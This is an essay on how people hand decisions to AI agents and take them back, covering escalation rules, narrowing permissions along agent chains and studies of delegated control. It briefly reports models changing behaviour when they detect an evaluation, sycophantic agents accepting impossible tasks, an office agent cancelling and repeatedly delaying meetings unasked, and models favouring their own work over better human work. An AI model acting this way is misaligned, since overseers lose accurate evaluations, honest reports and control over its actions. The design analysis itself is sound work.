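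Organisation theorists use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. Tomašev and colleagues say that safety filters and system instructions set the limits of this zone for today's AI systems, and that the model complies with whatever does not trigger a hard violation. This is a simplification, since chatbots do sometimes question a harmless request, but a filter that looks for forbidden requests will not catch a permitted request that makes no sense in the circumstances.

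The gap matters more when agents pass work to one another. The patron might ask a planning agent to have the kitchen clear by six. The planning agent tells a cleaning agent to empty every surface, and the cleaning agent tells the robot to throw away whatever is on the counter, including the finished sauce. None of these instructions is forbidden, and each is a reasonable reading of the one before. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to have "dynamic cognitive friction", the ability to recognise when a request is technically safe but ambiguous enough in context to question or check with a human. Any of the three agents could have asked whether to keep the sauce.

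The same paper recommends "steeper authority gradients" for actions that cannot be undone, such as deleting a database, than for reversible ones, such as drafting an email. Taken literally, this conflicts with its warning that a steep gradient suppresses objections, because objections matter most just before an irreversible step. Designers can avoid the conflict by giving an agent no authority to delete anything but letting it warn, unprompted, that a deletion looks like a mistake.

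*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a design, so it offers no data on how often agents object to a faulty order. Researchers could measure this by planting errors, as some pilot training does. The NTSB recommended that the pilot flying sometimes make a deliberate mistake in the simulator, so that the pilot monitoring has a real error to challenge. US Airways used subtle equipment failures for a similar purpose. According to Sumwalt and colleagues, trainees were likely to miss these failures at first but usually understood the importance of monitoring by the third session.

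A developer could likewise plant faulty instructions among an agent's ordinary tasks and count how many it questions. The faulty instructions would have to look like real work, because in experiments cited by Tomašev and colleagues, advanced models detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. The test would also need plenty of sound instructions, to measure how often the agent objects without good reason.

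### Too many warnings

El Faro's off-course alarm first sounded at 2:53 a.m. and went off repeatedly over the next hour. At 4:12 the chief mate told the master that he had switched it off because it was "going off every five seconds". This was reasonable, since the officers already knew that the wind was pushing the ship around, and the alarm probably made no difference to the outcome. But people also tend to stop listening to a colleague who warns too often, and the third mate's remark about Chicken Little suggests that he was worried about becoming that colleague.

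Even a fairly accurate AI can produce mostly false alarms if faulty orders are rare. If 10 of every 1,000 orders are faulty, and an agent objects to 90% of the faulty orders and 10% of the sound ones, it will raise 9 justified objections and 99 unjustified ones. Only one objection in 12 will be right, and the commander will soon stop reading them. If the agent instead objects to only 1% of the sound orders, it will raise about 10 unjustified objections along with the same 9 justified ones, so nearly half of its objections will be justified.

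Asking the agent to object only when it is confident would help if its confidence were reliable, but Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. The burden on the commander also grows with the number of agents. If ten agents of the first kind each received 1,000 orders, together they would raise more than a thousand objections.

Designers can reduce the burden by matching the interruption to the possible harm. A robot that thinks the sauce needs salt can mention it when the patron next looks in, but one told to leave a burner on overnight should ask at once. Designers could also borrow from the go-around rule and let a few serious objections take effect automatically. An agent that doubts an order to delete a database could wait until a human has read its objection and confirmed the order, while one that doubts the wording of a draft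 email could note its concern and carry on.

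## How a domain is delegated, step by step

Under delegated domain control, the delegate makes most decisions within a domain without asking, so the commander has fewer proposals to approve and fewer objections to read. In return, the two sides have to agree beforehand on what the domain contains and when the delegate should ask for help. A complete delegation has six steps:

1. The delegator, who is handing over the task, defines the domain and its limits.
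2. The delegator offers the domain to a delegate.
3. The delegate accepts or refuses.
4. The delegate does the work and reports on it.
5. The delegate escalates, passing a decision back up, if a condition they agreed on arises.
6. The delegate returns the domain, or the delegator revokes it.

### Defining the domain

An instruction can specify a result, a method or both. Miller, in *Delegation Architectures* (2005), a paper on controlling unmanned military vehicles, lists five kinds of instruction and what a subordinate owes in response to each:

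- **A goal:** achieve it by any available means, or report that you can't.
- **A plan:** follow it regardless of the outcome, or report that you can't.
- **Something to avoid:** avoid it, or report that you can't.
- **Something to include:** include it, or report that you can't.
- **A policy that ranks outcomes:** get the best result you can according to the ranking.

If the patron tells the household robot to keep the sauce from burning, the robot has a goal and may turn down the heat or add water. If the patron tells it to stir every two minutes on medium heat, it has a plan, and on Miller's definition it should keep following that plan even if the sauce starts to burn. A patron who wants the robot to use its judgement should state the goal and any limits, such as "no cream".

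Miller's Playbook, a planning interface named after a sports team's book of set moves, lets a supervisor choose how much of a plan to specify. In a prototype for unmanned combat aircraft, the mission leader picks a play such as "Airfield Denial" and must supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The leader can leave the rest to planning software or specify details such as whether the aircraft approach in formation. As few as five selections can produce a workable plan for several aircraft because the leader and the software share a model of what each play involves. The leader doesn't have to explain, for example, that an attack begins with an approach. Miller also worked with Raja Parasuraman and others on a version for a robot game called RoboFlag.

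A definition should also separate permission to plan from permission to act. Tate, in *Authority Management* (1993), describes O-Plan, a system from the University of Edinburgh in which one agent assigns tasks, another plans them and another carries them out. Tate's example is a military evacuation of civilians from a fictional island. In the US procedure it follows, a commander receives authority through a series of orders, though superiors can skip some of the earlier ones:

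| Order | What the commander may plan | What the commander may carry out |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | An outline | Nothing |
| Planning | A detailed plan | Nothing |
| Alert | A detailed plan | Mobilisation only |
| Execute | A detailed plan | Every phase |

Tate wanted O-Plan to work the same way. For each phase of a mission, the planner would work down to the authorised level of detail, then pause until it received authority to go further. The execution agent would need separate permission to start each phase. At the time, O-Plan had only a simple menu for giving these permissions.

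Even planning can require permission, because a plan can have effects before anyone carries it out. Tate points out that preparing a plan and making it public may be enough to counter a threat. A robot planning a surprise party spoils the surprise if it asks the guest of honour about free evenings.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose that the delegator decide how to check the result before handing over the task. If the result is too subjective or expensive to check, the delegator should divide the task into smaller pieces until each has a workable check. This suits software, where automated tests can check each part. It helps less with a sauce that has to taste good, because dividing the work doesn't produce an objective test for flavour. Tomašev and colleagues also accept that formal delegation may not be worth the trouble for short, low-stakes tasks.

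If the delegator doesn't define the domain, each side makes its own assumptions about what it includes. The patron may think that a robot watching the sauce will also watch the next burner, while the robot treats that burner as the patron's responsibility.

### Allocation schemes and patterns in European aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines an AI's domain at two levels in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* (2024), which guides companies seeking approval for machine learning in aviation. The allocation scheme is every task the AI could ever hold, and the allocation pattern is the tasks it holds at a particular time. The scheme for an AI that manages altitude might include the flaps, the thrust and the autopilot's altitude setting, but no functions unrelated to altitude. During the cruise, its pattern might include only monitoring and managing speed to hold the altitude.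 In the initial climb, the pattern might also include controlling the flaps and the aircraft's attitude (the angle at which it flies).

These terms help distinguish two kinds of AI at EASA's Level 2. At this level, the AI can choose and carry out actions, but the human can override it at any time and remains accountable. At Level 2A, cooperation, the AI helps the human achieve the human's goal, and the designers fix the allocation pattern in advance. At Level 2B, collaboration, the human and the AI share a goal and can change the pattern as they work. The scheme stays fixed at both levels. A 2A designer could presumably specify one pattern for the climb and another for the cruise, but the crew could not add a third in flight. Changing the pattern during the work requires conversation, so EASA considers communication essential at Level 2B but not at Level 2A.

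EASA's example of Level 2B is a descent. The AI takes responsibility for speed, so it manages the throttle and airbrakes. The pilot takes responsibility for attitude and trim, the adjustment that holds the attitude without constant pressure on the controls, and does not interfere with the throttles. Under EASA's general principles, either partner can hold a given task, but not both at once, and every task should be "discrete and complete".

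The physics of flight makes that last requirement difficult to meet. Suppose the pilot lowers the nose to descend faster. The aircraft speeds up, so the AI reduces the thrust and then extends the airbrakes. If the pilot lowers the nose further, the AI may have no way left to slow the aircraft down, even though the pilot hasn't touched its controls. The AI needs to report that it can't hold the speed, and the two need a rule for what happens next. The pilot might raise the nose, accept a higher speed within the aircraft's limits, or take over the speed as well. Taking over the speed would change the pattern within the same scheme.

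EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other member's approval. By that definition the AI has authority over the speed, even though the pilot can override it. Level 2B is therefore a delegated domain inside a hierarchy, much like a first officer's turn at the controls.

Later EASA documents have changed some of the names but seem to keep the distinction between 2A and 2B. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that Level 2 is called "Human-AI teaming" there, as in Issue 02. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03, and its announcement calls Level 2 "human-AI cooperation and collaboration". According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, the draft keeps 2A and 2B but uses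 "human-AI teaming" only for 2B. An EASA (2026) paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators also lists a Level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with a user. None of these accounts mentions a change to the allocation scheme or pattern, but they are too brief to rule one out.

### Offering and accepting

Pilots commonly hand over the controls with a three-part exchange. The pilot who is flying says, "You have the flight controls." The other pilot takes hold of them and replies, "I have the flight controls." The first pilot says again, "You have the flight controls," and checks that the other pilot has them.

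The first pilot keeps flying until the other accepts, so an unheard offer does no harm. If no reply were required, the first pilot might let go while the other was busy with the radio, leaving nobody flying. The first pilot then confirms hearing the reply, because otherwise the second could not be sure it had been heard, and both might keep steering.

Under international watchkeeping rules, a ship's officer must not hand over the watch to a relief who seems unfit for duty, and must tell the master instead. If the ship is manoeuvring to avoid a hazard, the officer must finish the manoeuvre before handing over.

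Software can let possible delegates volunteer. In the contract net, which Reid Smith introduced in 1980, an agent announces a task, other agents that can do the work bid according to their capabilities, and the announcer picks one. Tomašev and colleagues propose markets in which people and AI agents could bid and negotiate before committing. The resulting contract would protect both the delegator and the delegate, for example by compensating the delegate if the delegator cancels the task.

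Under O-Plan's design, an agent accepts a piece of a plan only if the description is clear, the agent can deal with the unfinished parts, and it knows where the piece fits into its own plan. This check catches requests the agent can't process. It would be less useful with a language model, which can confidently answer almost any request, including one it has misunderstood.

A refusal is most useful when it comes with a reason. Playbook's planning software reports when it can't make a workable plan, for instance because the aircraft doesn't have enough fuel to reach the target. The leader can then choose a nearer target. A sycophantic agent might accept the impossible mission, and the leader would learn about the fuel shortage much later.

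A delegator also needs to know how to interpret a delegate's silence, since a delegate that hasn't replied may already be working on the task, as happened in the Nottingham rescue game.

### Doing the work and reporting on it

A harbour pilot directs a ship without taking command of it. The pilot boards near the port and gives steering and engine orders, because the pilot knows the local channels and currents better than the master. Before the passage, the master tells the pilot how the ship handles, and the pilot explains the intended route. The ship's officers follow the pilot's orders but keep checking the ship's position. An officer who doubts what the pilot is doing should ask for an explanation. If the doubt remains, the officer must call the master, and can act before the master arrives. The Panama Canal is unusual because its rules give the pilot control of the ship's navigation and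 movement.

In November 2007 the container ship Cosco Busan left Oakland in fog, under a pilot's direction, and hit the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge. US investigators attributed the accident partly to the pilot's use of medicines that impaired his thinking. They also blamed the lack of a thorough discussion between master and pilot before departure, poor communication during the passage and the master's ineffective oversight. If a master hasn't heard the pilot's plan, they will struggle to notice when the ship deviates from it.

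A delegator can monitor the work as it happens or check only the result, by which time it may be too late to fix a mistake. Tomašev and colleagues recommend monitoring the process when a task is long or critical, although this takes more resources. The delegate might report when it starts, reaches a milestone, runs short of resources and finishes. They want the two sides to agree on how often to report before the work starts. Otherwise the delegator has to interrupt the delegate for updates or go without them.

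Reporting gets harder when the delegate passes on part of the task. Suppose agent A delegates to agent B, which delegates a piece to agent C. A may have no contract with C and no access to C's work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B check the work and send A a digitally signed report on it. The signature shows that the report came from B unaltered, but B may have checked carelessly, so the researchers also suggest that an independent body certify B's methods of checking.

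### Escalating a decision

In standing orders, a ship's master tells the officers on watch when to call him or her. The orders often give figures, such as the visibility below which an officer must call or the closest distance at which another ship may pass. They also cover events such as an engine failure, and they usually include an instruction to call whenever in doubt. With a figure, a junior officer doesn't have to judge whether a problem is serious enough to wake the master. The instruction to call when in doubt covers situations the master did not foresee.

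El Faro's officers called the master, but he stayed in his cabin and kept to the planned course. An escalation rule should therefore also bind the person who receives the call. For example, it could require the master to come to the bridge and look at the latest forecast before answering.

Sometimes a delegate can't call for help. Many ships have an alarm that the officer on watch must reset every few minutes. If the officer has fallen asleep, the alarm sounds on the bridge and then alerts the master or another officer. An AI agent can also stop responding, so a delegator should decide in advance how long a silence to tolerate.

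For Tomašev and colleagues, the response to a failure depends mainly on whether the damage can be undone. If an agent fails at a reversible task, the system may automatically give the task to another agent. If the task is critical and irreversible, the system should stop immediately or call a human. They warn that automatic reassignment can become unstable, with a task going back and forth between agents that can barely do it. A waiting period before an agent can bid again would slow this down.

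*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the company ChainIT, proposes payment conditions that software can check. An agent may pay without asking within limits on purpose, recipient and amount. A new recipient or a larger amount requires approval from a person with the authority to give it. That person approves the exact transaction, so the agent can't get approval for one payment and then send another.

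Long chains of agents may go wrong without any single agent crossing a limit. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. Accepting liability means little unless somebody can pay for the damage. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, point out that AI agents are not legal persons and propose tying each agent's actions to a responsible human for a limited time. So in practice, the person or company behind the agent would have to accept the liability.

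### Returning and revoking a domain

When a ship's master comes onto the bridge, international watchkeeping rules keep the officer on watch responsible for navigation until the master specifically says they are taking over and both understand this. Without this rule, the master might give a single steering order and assume the officer was still in charge, while the officer assumed the master had taken over.

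Permissions in software often end without any such conversation. For high-stakes tasks, Tomašev and colleagues would grant access only when an agent needs it and for as long as the task lasts. They would also cancel access automatically if the agent's reputation score fell suddenly or a monitor detected suspicious behaviour. In the system that Blackburn and colleagues describe, a payment credential works once, for one exact transaction, and soon expires. Expiry protects a delegator who forgets to revoke a permission and gives a thief less time to use a stolen one.

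However, expiry is safe only if no harm results when nobody controls the domain. A payment permission can lapse harmlessly, but if the robot's permission to use the stove expires while a burner is lit, the flame is left unattended. The robot should keep control until someone else accepts it, or turn the burner off before its permission expires. Similarly, an AI that controls an aircraft's speed shouldn't simply let go of the throttle at a set time.

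Whoever takes the domain back also needs to know its current state. An officer going off watch tells the relief the ship's position, course and speed and points out nearby traffic. A robot handing back control of the sauce should say that the burner is on low and the sauce needs another ten minutes. If it leaves this out, the patron may turn up the heat under a sauce that is nearly done.

### Narrowing authority along a chain

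An agent that has accepted a domain might hand part of it to another agent. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes that each agent carry a capability token. This is a digitally signed file that identifies the agent, whoever granted it permission and the resource the permission covers. It can also state limits, such as a purpose, a budget and whether the agent may delegate further.

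Tomašev and colleagues want an agent that delegates part of its task to pass on only the permissions needed for that part. A faulty or hijacked agent at the end of the chain can then do only limited damage. Suppose the patron asks a planning agent to organise a dinner party on Saturday. The planning agent delegates the shopping to a second agent, which asks a third to check prices:

| | Planning agent | Shopping agent | Price-checking agent |
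|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Organise the dinner | Buy the ingredients | Check ingredient prices |
| Information | Menu, guest list, address | Menu, address | Menu |
| Actions | Read, message, buy, delegate | Read, buy, delegate | Read |
| Outside contacts | Guests and shops | One supermarket | One supermarket |
| Spending limit | £120 | £80 | £0 |
| Permission expires | Saturday, 6 p.m. | Saturday, noon | Friday, 6 p.m. |
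| Further links allowed | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Except for the spending limit and the expiry time, the rows correspond to the five conditions in *DelegateGuard* (2026). A new grant's purpose must fall within that of its parent, the grant it comes from. Its information, actions and destinations must each be a subset of the parent's, and the number of further links it allows must be smaller. In the paper's example, an agent that coordinates the summary of a confidential contract delegates the formatting to another agent, which may send its output only to the user. If the coordinating agent tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the system rejects the grant before the formatting agent can act. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) also limits chain length with a number, where zero forbids further delegation and one allows a single link.

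The rule works for a chain of any length. If A, B and C are the sets of actions open to the planning, shopping and price-checking agents, then C ⊆ B and B ⊆ A imply C ⊆ A, so no agent further down can gain an action that the patron did not grant to the planning agent. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves this by induction, one link at a time. In its version, obligations, unlike permissions, must all pass from parent to child, and the child may receive more. If the planning agent has to ask the patron before buying alcohol, so does the shopping agent.

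The chain has to be checked whenever an agent uses its authority. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), the software runs a new check each time rather than relying on an earlier one, starting with the last agent and working back to the original grant. At every link, it verifies the signature, confirms that the grant is no wider than its parent and looks for a revocation. Suppose the patron cancels the dinner at 10 a.m. on Saturday and revokes the planning agent's grant. When the shopping agent tries to pay at 11, the check fails, even though the agent's own permission lasts until noon.

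These checks can be fast. *Access Control for Agentic AI* cites a technical report on another system, cA2A. In the report's tests on 5,400 generated chains, cA2A took about 0.22 milliseconds per link to check a chain, and it rejected attempts to reuse credentials or splice parts of different chains together. Tests on generated chains can show that software enforces the limits it receives, but not whether people and agents choose sensible limits.

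Many systems don't yet narrow permissions in this way. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets an app act for a user without the user's password. *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that an extension of OAuth can record who is acting for whom along a chain but doesn't calculate a smaller permission at each link. A complete record would help the patron find out who bought £500 of wine but wouldn't stop the purchase.

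Even if each delegation narrows the spending limit, the combined total can still be too large. The planning agent could give £80 to the shopping agent and another £80 to a wine-buying agent. Each amount is below £120, but together they come to £160. The system therefore has to track the shared budget and set money aside before it approves a purchase. Blackburn and colleagues do this to prevent two simultaneous payments from spending the same money.

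Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. *Bounded Agents* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read documents and send email, so it could send a confidential document to an outsider. A safer rule would depend on what the agent had already done, for example by blocking email to outsiders once it had opened a confidential file.

A narrower permission does not guarantee that the agent understands the task either. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how a coordinating agent may summarise the user's request and pass on only part of it, so that the final action has valid credentials but little connection to what the user approved. The shopping agent in the table never sees the guest list. If the planning agent does not pass on that one guest is allergic to nuts, the shopping agent can buy a walnut sauce without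 exceeding its limits.

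## Deciding who should control a domain and when to move it

Even a well-defined domain can be assigned to the wrong member. The simplest way to choose is to estimate how good each member's decisions would be, subtract a penalty for delay and disruption, and give the domain to the member with the higher expected value. The penalty covers interrupting someone to ask, waiting for the answer and switching control, which takes time because the new member has to understand the situation before deciding anything.

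A small difference in ability often doesn't justify a handover, because switching carries a penalty. Suppose each of the household robot's decisions about the sauce is worth half a point more than the patron's, and briefing the robot loses two points. The patron should hand over only if more than four decisions remain.

### Ask, wait, then act

The choice is harder when the better decision-maker may not answer. Suppose the sauce is separating while the patron is in the garden with a phone. The patron's decision about how to rescue it would be worth 10 points and the robot's 7. Each minute of delay subtracts half a point. The patron answers after one minute with probability 0.6, and otherwise after 30 minutes.

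| What the robot does | Value if the patron answers after 1 minute | Value if the patron answers after 30 minutes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Asks and waits for the answer | 9.5 | −5 | 3.7 |
| Asks, waits 1 minute, then acts | 9.5 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Waiting for the patron gives the worst result, even though the patron is the better cook. After a minute of silence, the robot knows that the answer is 29 minutes away, so waiting for it would lose another 14.5 points and gain 3. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the answer came within six minutes.

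Asking first is better than acting at once if the chance of a quick answer is above one in six. But the table doesn't include the patron's annoyance at the interruption. If that annoyance lowers the score by more than 1.3 points, the robot should rescue the sauce without asking.

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) call such a plan a transfer-of-control strategy in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, which first appeared in 2002. The strategy is a preplanned sequence of steps that either pass a decision to someone or change the team's arrangements to gain time. In their notation, H(5)A means that the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes for an answer, and acts itself if none comes. Many earlier systems chose only once, either acting or handing the decision over and waiting. Some handed it over whenever the agent was uncertain enough, so the robot would interrupt the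 patron in the garden even for a minor decision about parsley.

For a strategy of asking a human and then acting at time T, a simplified version of their formula is:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) · [Q_H − W(t)] dt + (1 − F) · [Q_A − W(T)]

EU is the expected value. Q_H and Q_A are the values of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the total value lost by waiting until time t. P(t) is the probability density of the human answering at time t, and F is the probability that the human answers by time T. The first term covers the cases where the human answers by T, and the second covers the rest. In the kitchen, these terms are 5.7 and 2.6.

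The agent should take the decision back once the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the difference in quality. If every minute of waiting loses the same amount and an answer is equally likely in every minute, the expected remaining wait never changes, so silence gives the agent no reason to stop waiting. If the patron took five minutes to answer on average, the robot should ask and wait however long it took, for an expected value of 7.5, but if the average were ten minutes, it should act at once. Waiting briefly and then acting makes sense when silence is informative, for example because it suggests that the patron has left the phone indoors, or when each further minute of delay loses more than the last.

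The robot could also gain time by taking the pan off the heat. If that subtracts one point but stops the sauce from getting worse, the robot can ask, wait a minute, move the pan and then wait for the patron, which raises the expected value to 9.1. In an example from Scerri and colleagues, gaining time is most valuable when the human is moderately likely to answer, because someone who answers quickly doesn't need the extra time and someone who almost never answers won't use it.

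### The Electric Elves

Scerri and colleagues developed the theory after a simpler method failed in their own office. Their research group at the University of Southern California used the Electric Elves, a system that gave each person a software agent named Friday. Friday could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user for presentations.

At first, Friday learned from its user's past choices both what to do and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely for an answer, which left colleagues sitting in a meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone. One user's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit ran out. Another user's Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

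A fixed limit works well when the agent decides nearly as well as its user, but badly when a wrong decision has serious consequences. The replacement used a Markov decision process, a method that finds the best action in each situation by considering possible future events and their probabilities. It accounted for users' locations because they took about five minutes to answer at their desks and about an hour on a handheld device. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the calculated value was 14.8 for acting alone, 41.9 for asking and then acting, and −277 for asking and waiting indefinitely. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking and then acting was worth no more than acting alone.

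The system monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months in 2000. For most users, about half of their meetings were delayed, and the agents usually made at least half of those delays on their own. None of the earlier serious mistakes recurred. These results from real use are encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, and its three authors were among the roughly ten users. Some users also started arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and moved the meeting.

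Users could restrict the calculation, for example by forbidding Friday to act on its own in the last five minutes before a meeting. This is useful when a user knows something the model leaves out. The calculation was sometimes unnecessary. For choosing a presenter, where the stakes hardly varied from week to week, three lines of code that asked and then acted did about as well as the full planner.

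### A manager that learns whom to trust

A designer may not know how good each party's decisions are. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024), in *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, propose a separate AI manager that learns this by watching. In their main example, a human driver and an automated driver share a car, and only one of them controls it at a time:

1. The manager picks a driver.
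2. That driver keeps control until the car violates a constraint, for example by going too fast or getting too close to another car.
3. The manager picks again, and may choose the same driver.
4. At the end of the trip the manager receives a score, which it uses to improve its choices.

The score is 1 for reaching the destination and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty of at most 1 for violations. The penalty depends on how often each kind of violation occurs and how serious it is. The manager therefore learns to prefer drivers who finish the trip without needing its attention. It doesn't need information about either driver's goals.

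Fuchs and colleagues tested this in a simulated four-way intersection with two other cars, which mostly did not try to avoid the team's car. When one driver was much better, the manager learned to rely on that driver. When the drivers were more evenly matched, some teams reached up to 187% of their best driver's solo performance. A team can outperform its best driver if each driver handles conditions that the other can't.

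Both drivers in the simulation were rule-following programs, however, and the researchers weakened their vision with darkness, fog, blocked views or an inability to recognise cars of a certain colour. A real driver who has been reading email needs time to understand the traffic before taking over, so the same switch would work less well.

A manager that waits for a violation may also act too late. The simulated drivers had to keep at least 10 metres from other cars, and the manager's limits were similar. But at the simulation's top speed of 9.5 metres per second and braking rate of 1.8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 25 metres to stop. A manager for real cars would have to act on predicted violations.

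### Switching without a manager

Game-theoretic models of switching, such as Flip-Team, have no manager. Each party decides when to take control, considering what the other is likely to do.

Suppose a pan catches fire with the patron and the robot equally close to it. The result is worth 9 points to both if exactly one of them deals with it, 4 if both reach for the pan and collide, and 0 if both hold back. They can get 9 points every time by agreeing that the patron always goes, or that the robot always does. Without an agreement, each may end up guessing. In the equilibrium where both guess, each reaches for the pan with probability 9/14, or about 64%. They then collide 41% of the time, both hold back 13% of the time, and the average result is 5.8 points. That is more than 3 points less than they would get with an agreement, even though they want the same thing.

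These approaches require different knowledge about the two parties:

| Approach | About the human | About the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Planned strategy | How good the human's decisions are, and how quickly they answer | How good the AI's decisions are |
| Learned manager | How trips went with the human in control, under various conditions | How trips went with the AI in control, under various conditions |
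| Switching game | The human's options and what each outcome is worth to them, which the AI must know too | The AI's options and what each outcome is worth to it, which the human must know too |

A planned strategy also needs an estimate of how much harm a delay would do. A learned manager doesn't need most of these estimates, but it has to be trained on many trips, including some that go badly, so much of the training would have to happen in simulation. The switching game's requirements are the hardest to meet, because people often don't know how an AI will weigh a situation, and the AI may misjudge them too.

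### A robot that assigns the work

Even if an AI makes better decisions, people may resent losing the authority to make them. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (2015), Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues tested this with 24 people recruited around a university campus. Each participant worked with a robot and a human assistant, played by an experimenter, to assemble a Lego model from eight kits of parts. The team had to fetch and inspect each kit and then build it, but the robot could only do the fetching.

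Every participant tried three arrangements, in varying order. In one, the robot assigned all the tasks. In another, the participant chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest. In the third, the participant assigned everything. In all three, the robot set the order of the tasks and software signaled each worker when to start.

| Who assigned the tasks | Assigning and ordering (seconds) | Assembly (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
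|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |
| Participant and robot | 108 | 564 | 672 |
| Participant | 315 | 582 | 897 |

The robot's plans were faster to make and to carry out, and both differences were statistically significant. But of the 347 seconds the team saved when the robot, rather than the participant, assigned everything, 285 came from planning. Participants wrote their assignments on blank paper and did each kind of assignment only once, so practice or a better planning tool might have removed much of the gap.

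Participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the tasks, and least willing if they had to assign everything themselves, although Gombolay and colleagues had expected people to prefer sharing the decision. One dissenter wrote that there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". A few participants wanted the robot to assign the work but let a person override it, an option the experiment did not include.

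The preference may have little to do with authority. Having the most authority also meant doing five minutes of tedious paperwork, which participants may simply have wanted to avoid. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by having the robot prepare a complete plan in every condition and varying only whether the participant could change it.

A second experiment replaced the robot with a human co-leader, who pretended to make the schedule while the same software did it. Planning times followed the same pattern, at 30, 106 and 220 seconds. But participants' ratings differed between the arrangements on only two questions: whether they were satisfied with the team's performance and whether the team had worked as fast as possible. The strong preference for giving up authority appeared with a robot but not clearly with a person. When participants chose their own tasks, those with a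 robot co-leader took on about 12% more work than the software would have given them, while those with a human co-leader took on about 11% less.

The task suited the scheduler unusually well. It had a clear goal, and the researchers had measured how long each worker took, so participants had almost no relevant information that the software lacked. Experienced workers often have knowledge that a scheduler lacks. Gombolay and colleagues cite research on aircraft carrier decks in which veteran operators' rules of thumb sometimes beat an optimisation program. Their own participants were students and young professionals who worked with the robot for a single 90-minute session and were not at risk of losing a job to it. A factory worker who expects to follow a robot's instructions for years may feel differently.

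### Comparing people and AI models in 2026

The Lego robot's software could do little besides scheduling. Current AI models can handle much broader domains, including some that until recently required trained researchers.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with human experts at designing experiments in AI research. The researcher, either a person or a model, decided which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. A separate AI wrote the code and ran the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip. The team recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of eight tasks, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each task.

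The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it could reach the same score with less than half the computing time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better, but by how much is uncertain. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert. By the expected-value rule, a laboratory with similar problems should usually let the model choose the experiments.

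That conclusion applies to a narrow domain. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the researchers a quick, reliable score for every solution, which real research often lacks. When they hid the score from two older models on four of the tasks, the models' efficiency fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. The strongest experts were still better at checking their results. They measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, the model whose transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn compared with the experts', rarely repeated an experiment to check. A laboratory could therefore let a model choose the experiments but have a person decide whether a small improvement is real.

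Any such division needs frequent review. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models on this benchmark has doubled about every three months. At that rate it quadruples in half a year, so a choice of member based on a January comparison could easily be wrong by July. A model may also refuse a task. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn left that task out of its score, but a laboratory that had delegated the task to it would have needed somebody else to do it.

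AI models seem to do less well at ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general ability. A general ranking is therefore a poor guide to who should control a particular domain.

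Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. If a model decides whether to do a task itself or pass it to a human, this bias would lead it to keep too many tasks. Someone else should compare the model's work with the human's, or at least check the model's comparisons against graded examples.

These results don't contradict Jaffe and Sherburn. On the research tasks, Epoch's testers saw models settle for their first attempts and struggle to pick out the key findings. When a benchmark keeps reporting a score, a model has a reason to try again, and the key finding is usually the highest-scoring solution.

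AI companies have meanwhile delegated a good deal of their own research to AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Claude led about 26% of this work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervise. It did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

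To make the estimate, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Models from the same family may share a mistaken view of what counts as leading, which could skew the exact percentage. The figure also doesn't show whether whoever does the work now is the one who would do it better. A company will presumably start by handing over the tasks its model does best, so success on the first quarter of tasks wouldn't show that the model was ready for the rest.

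### Losing the skill

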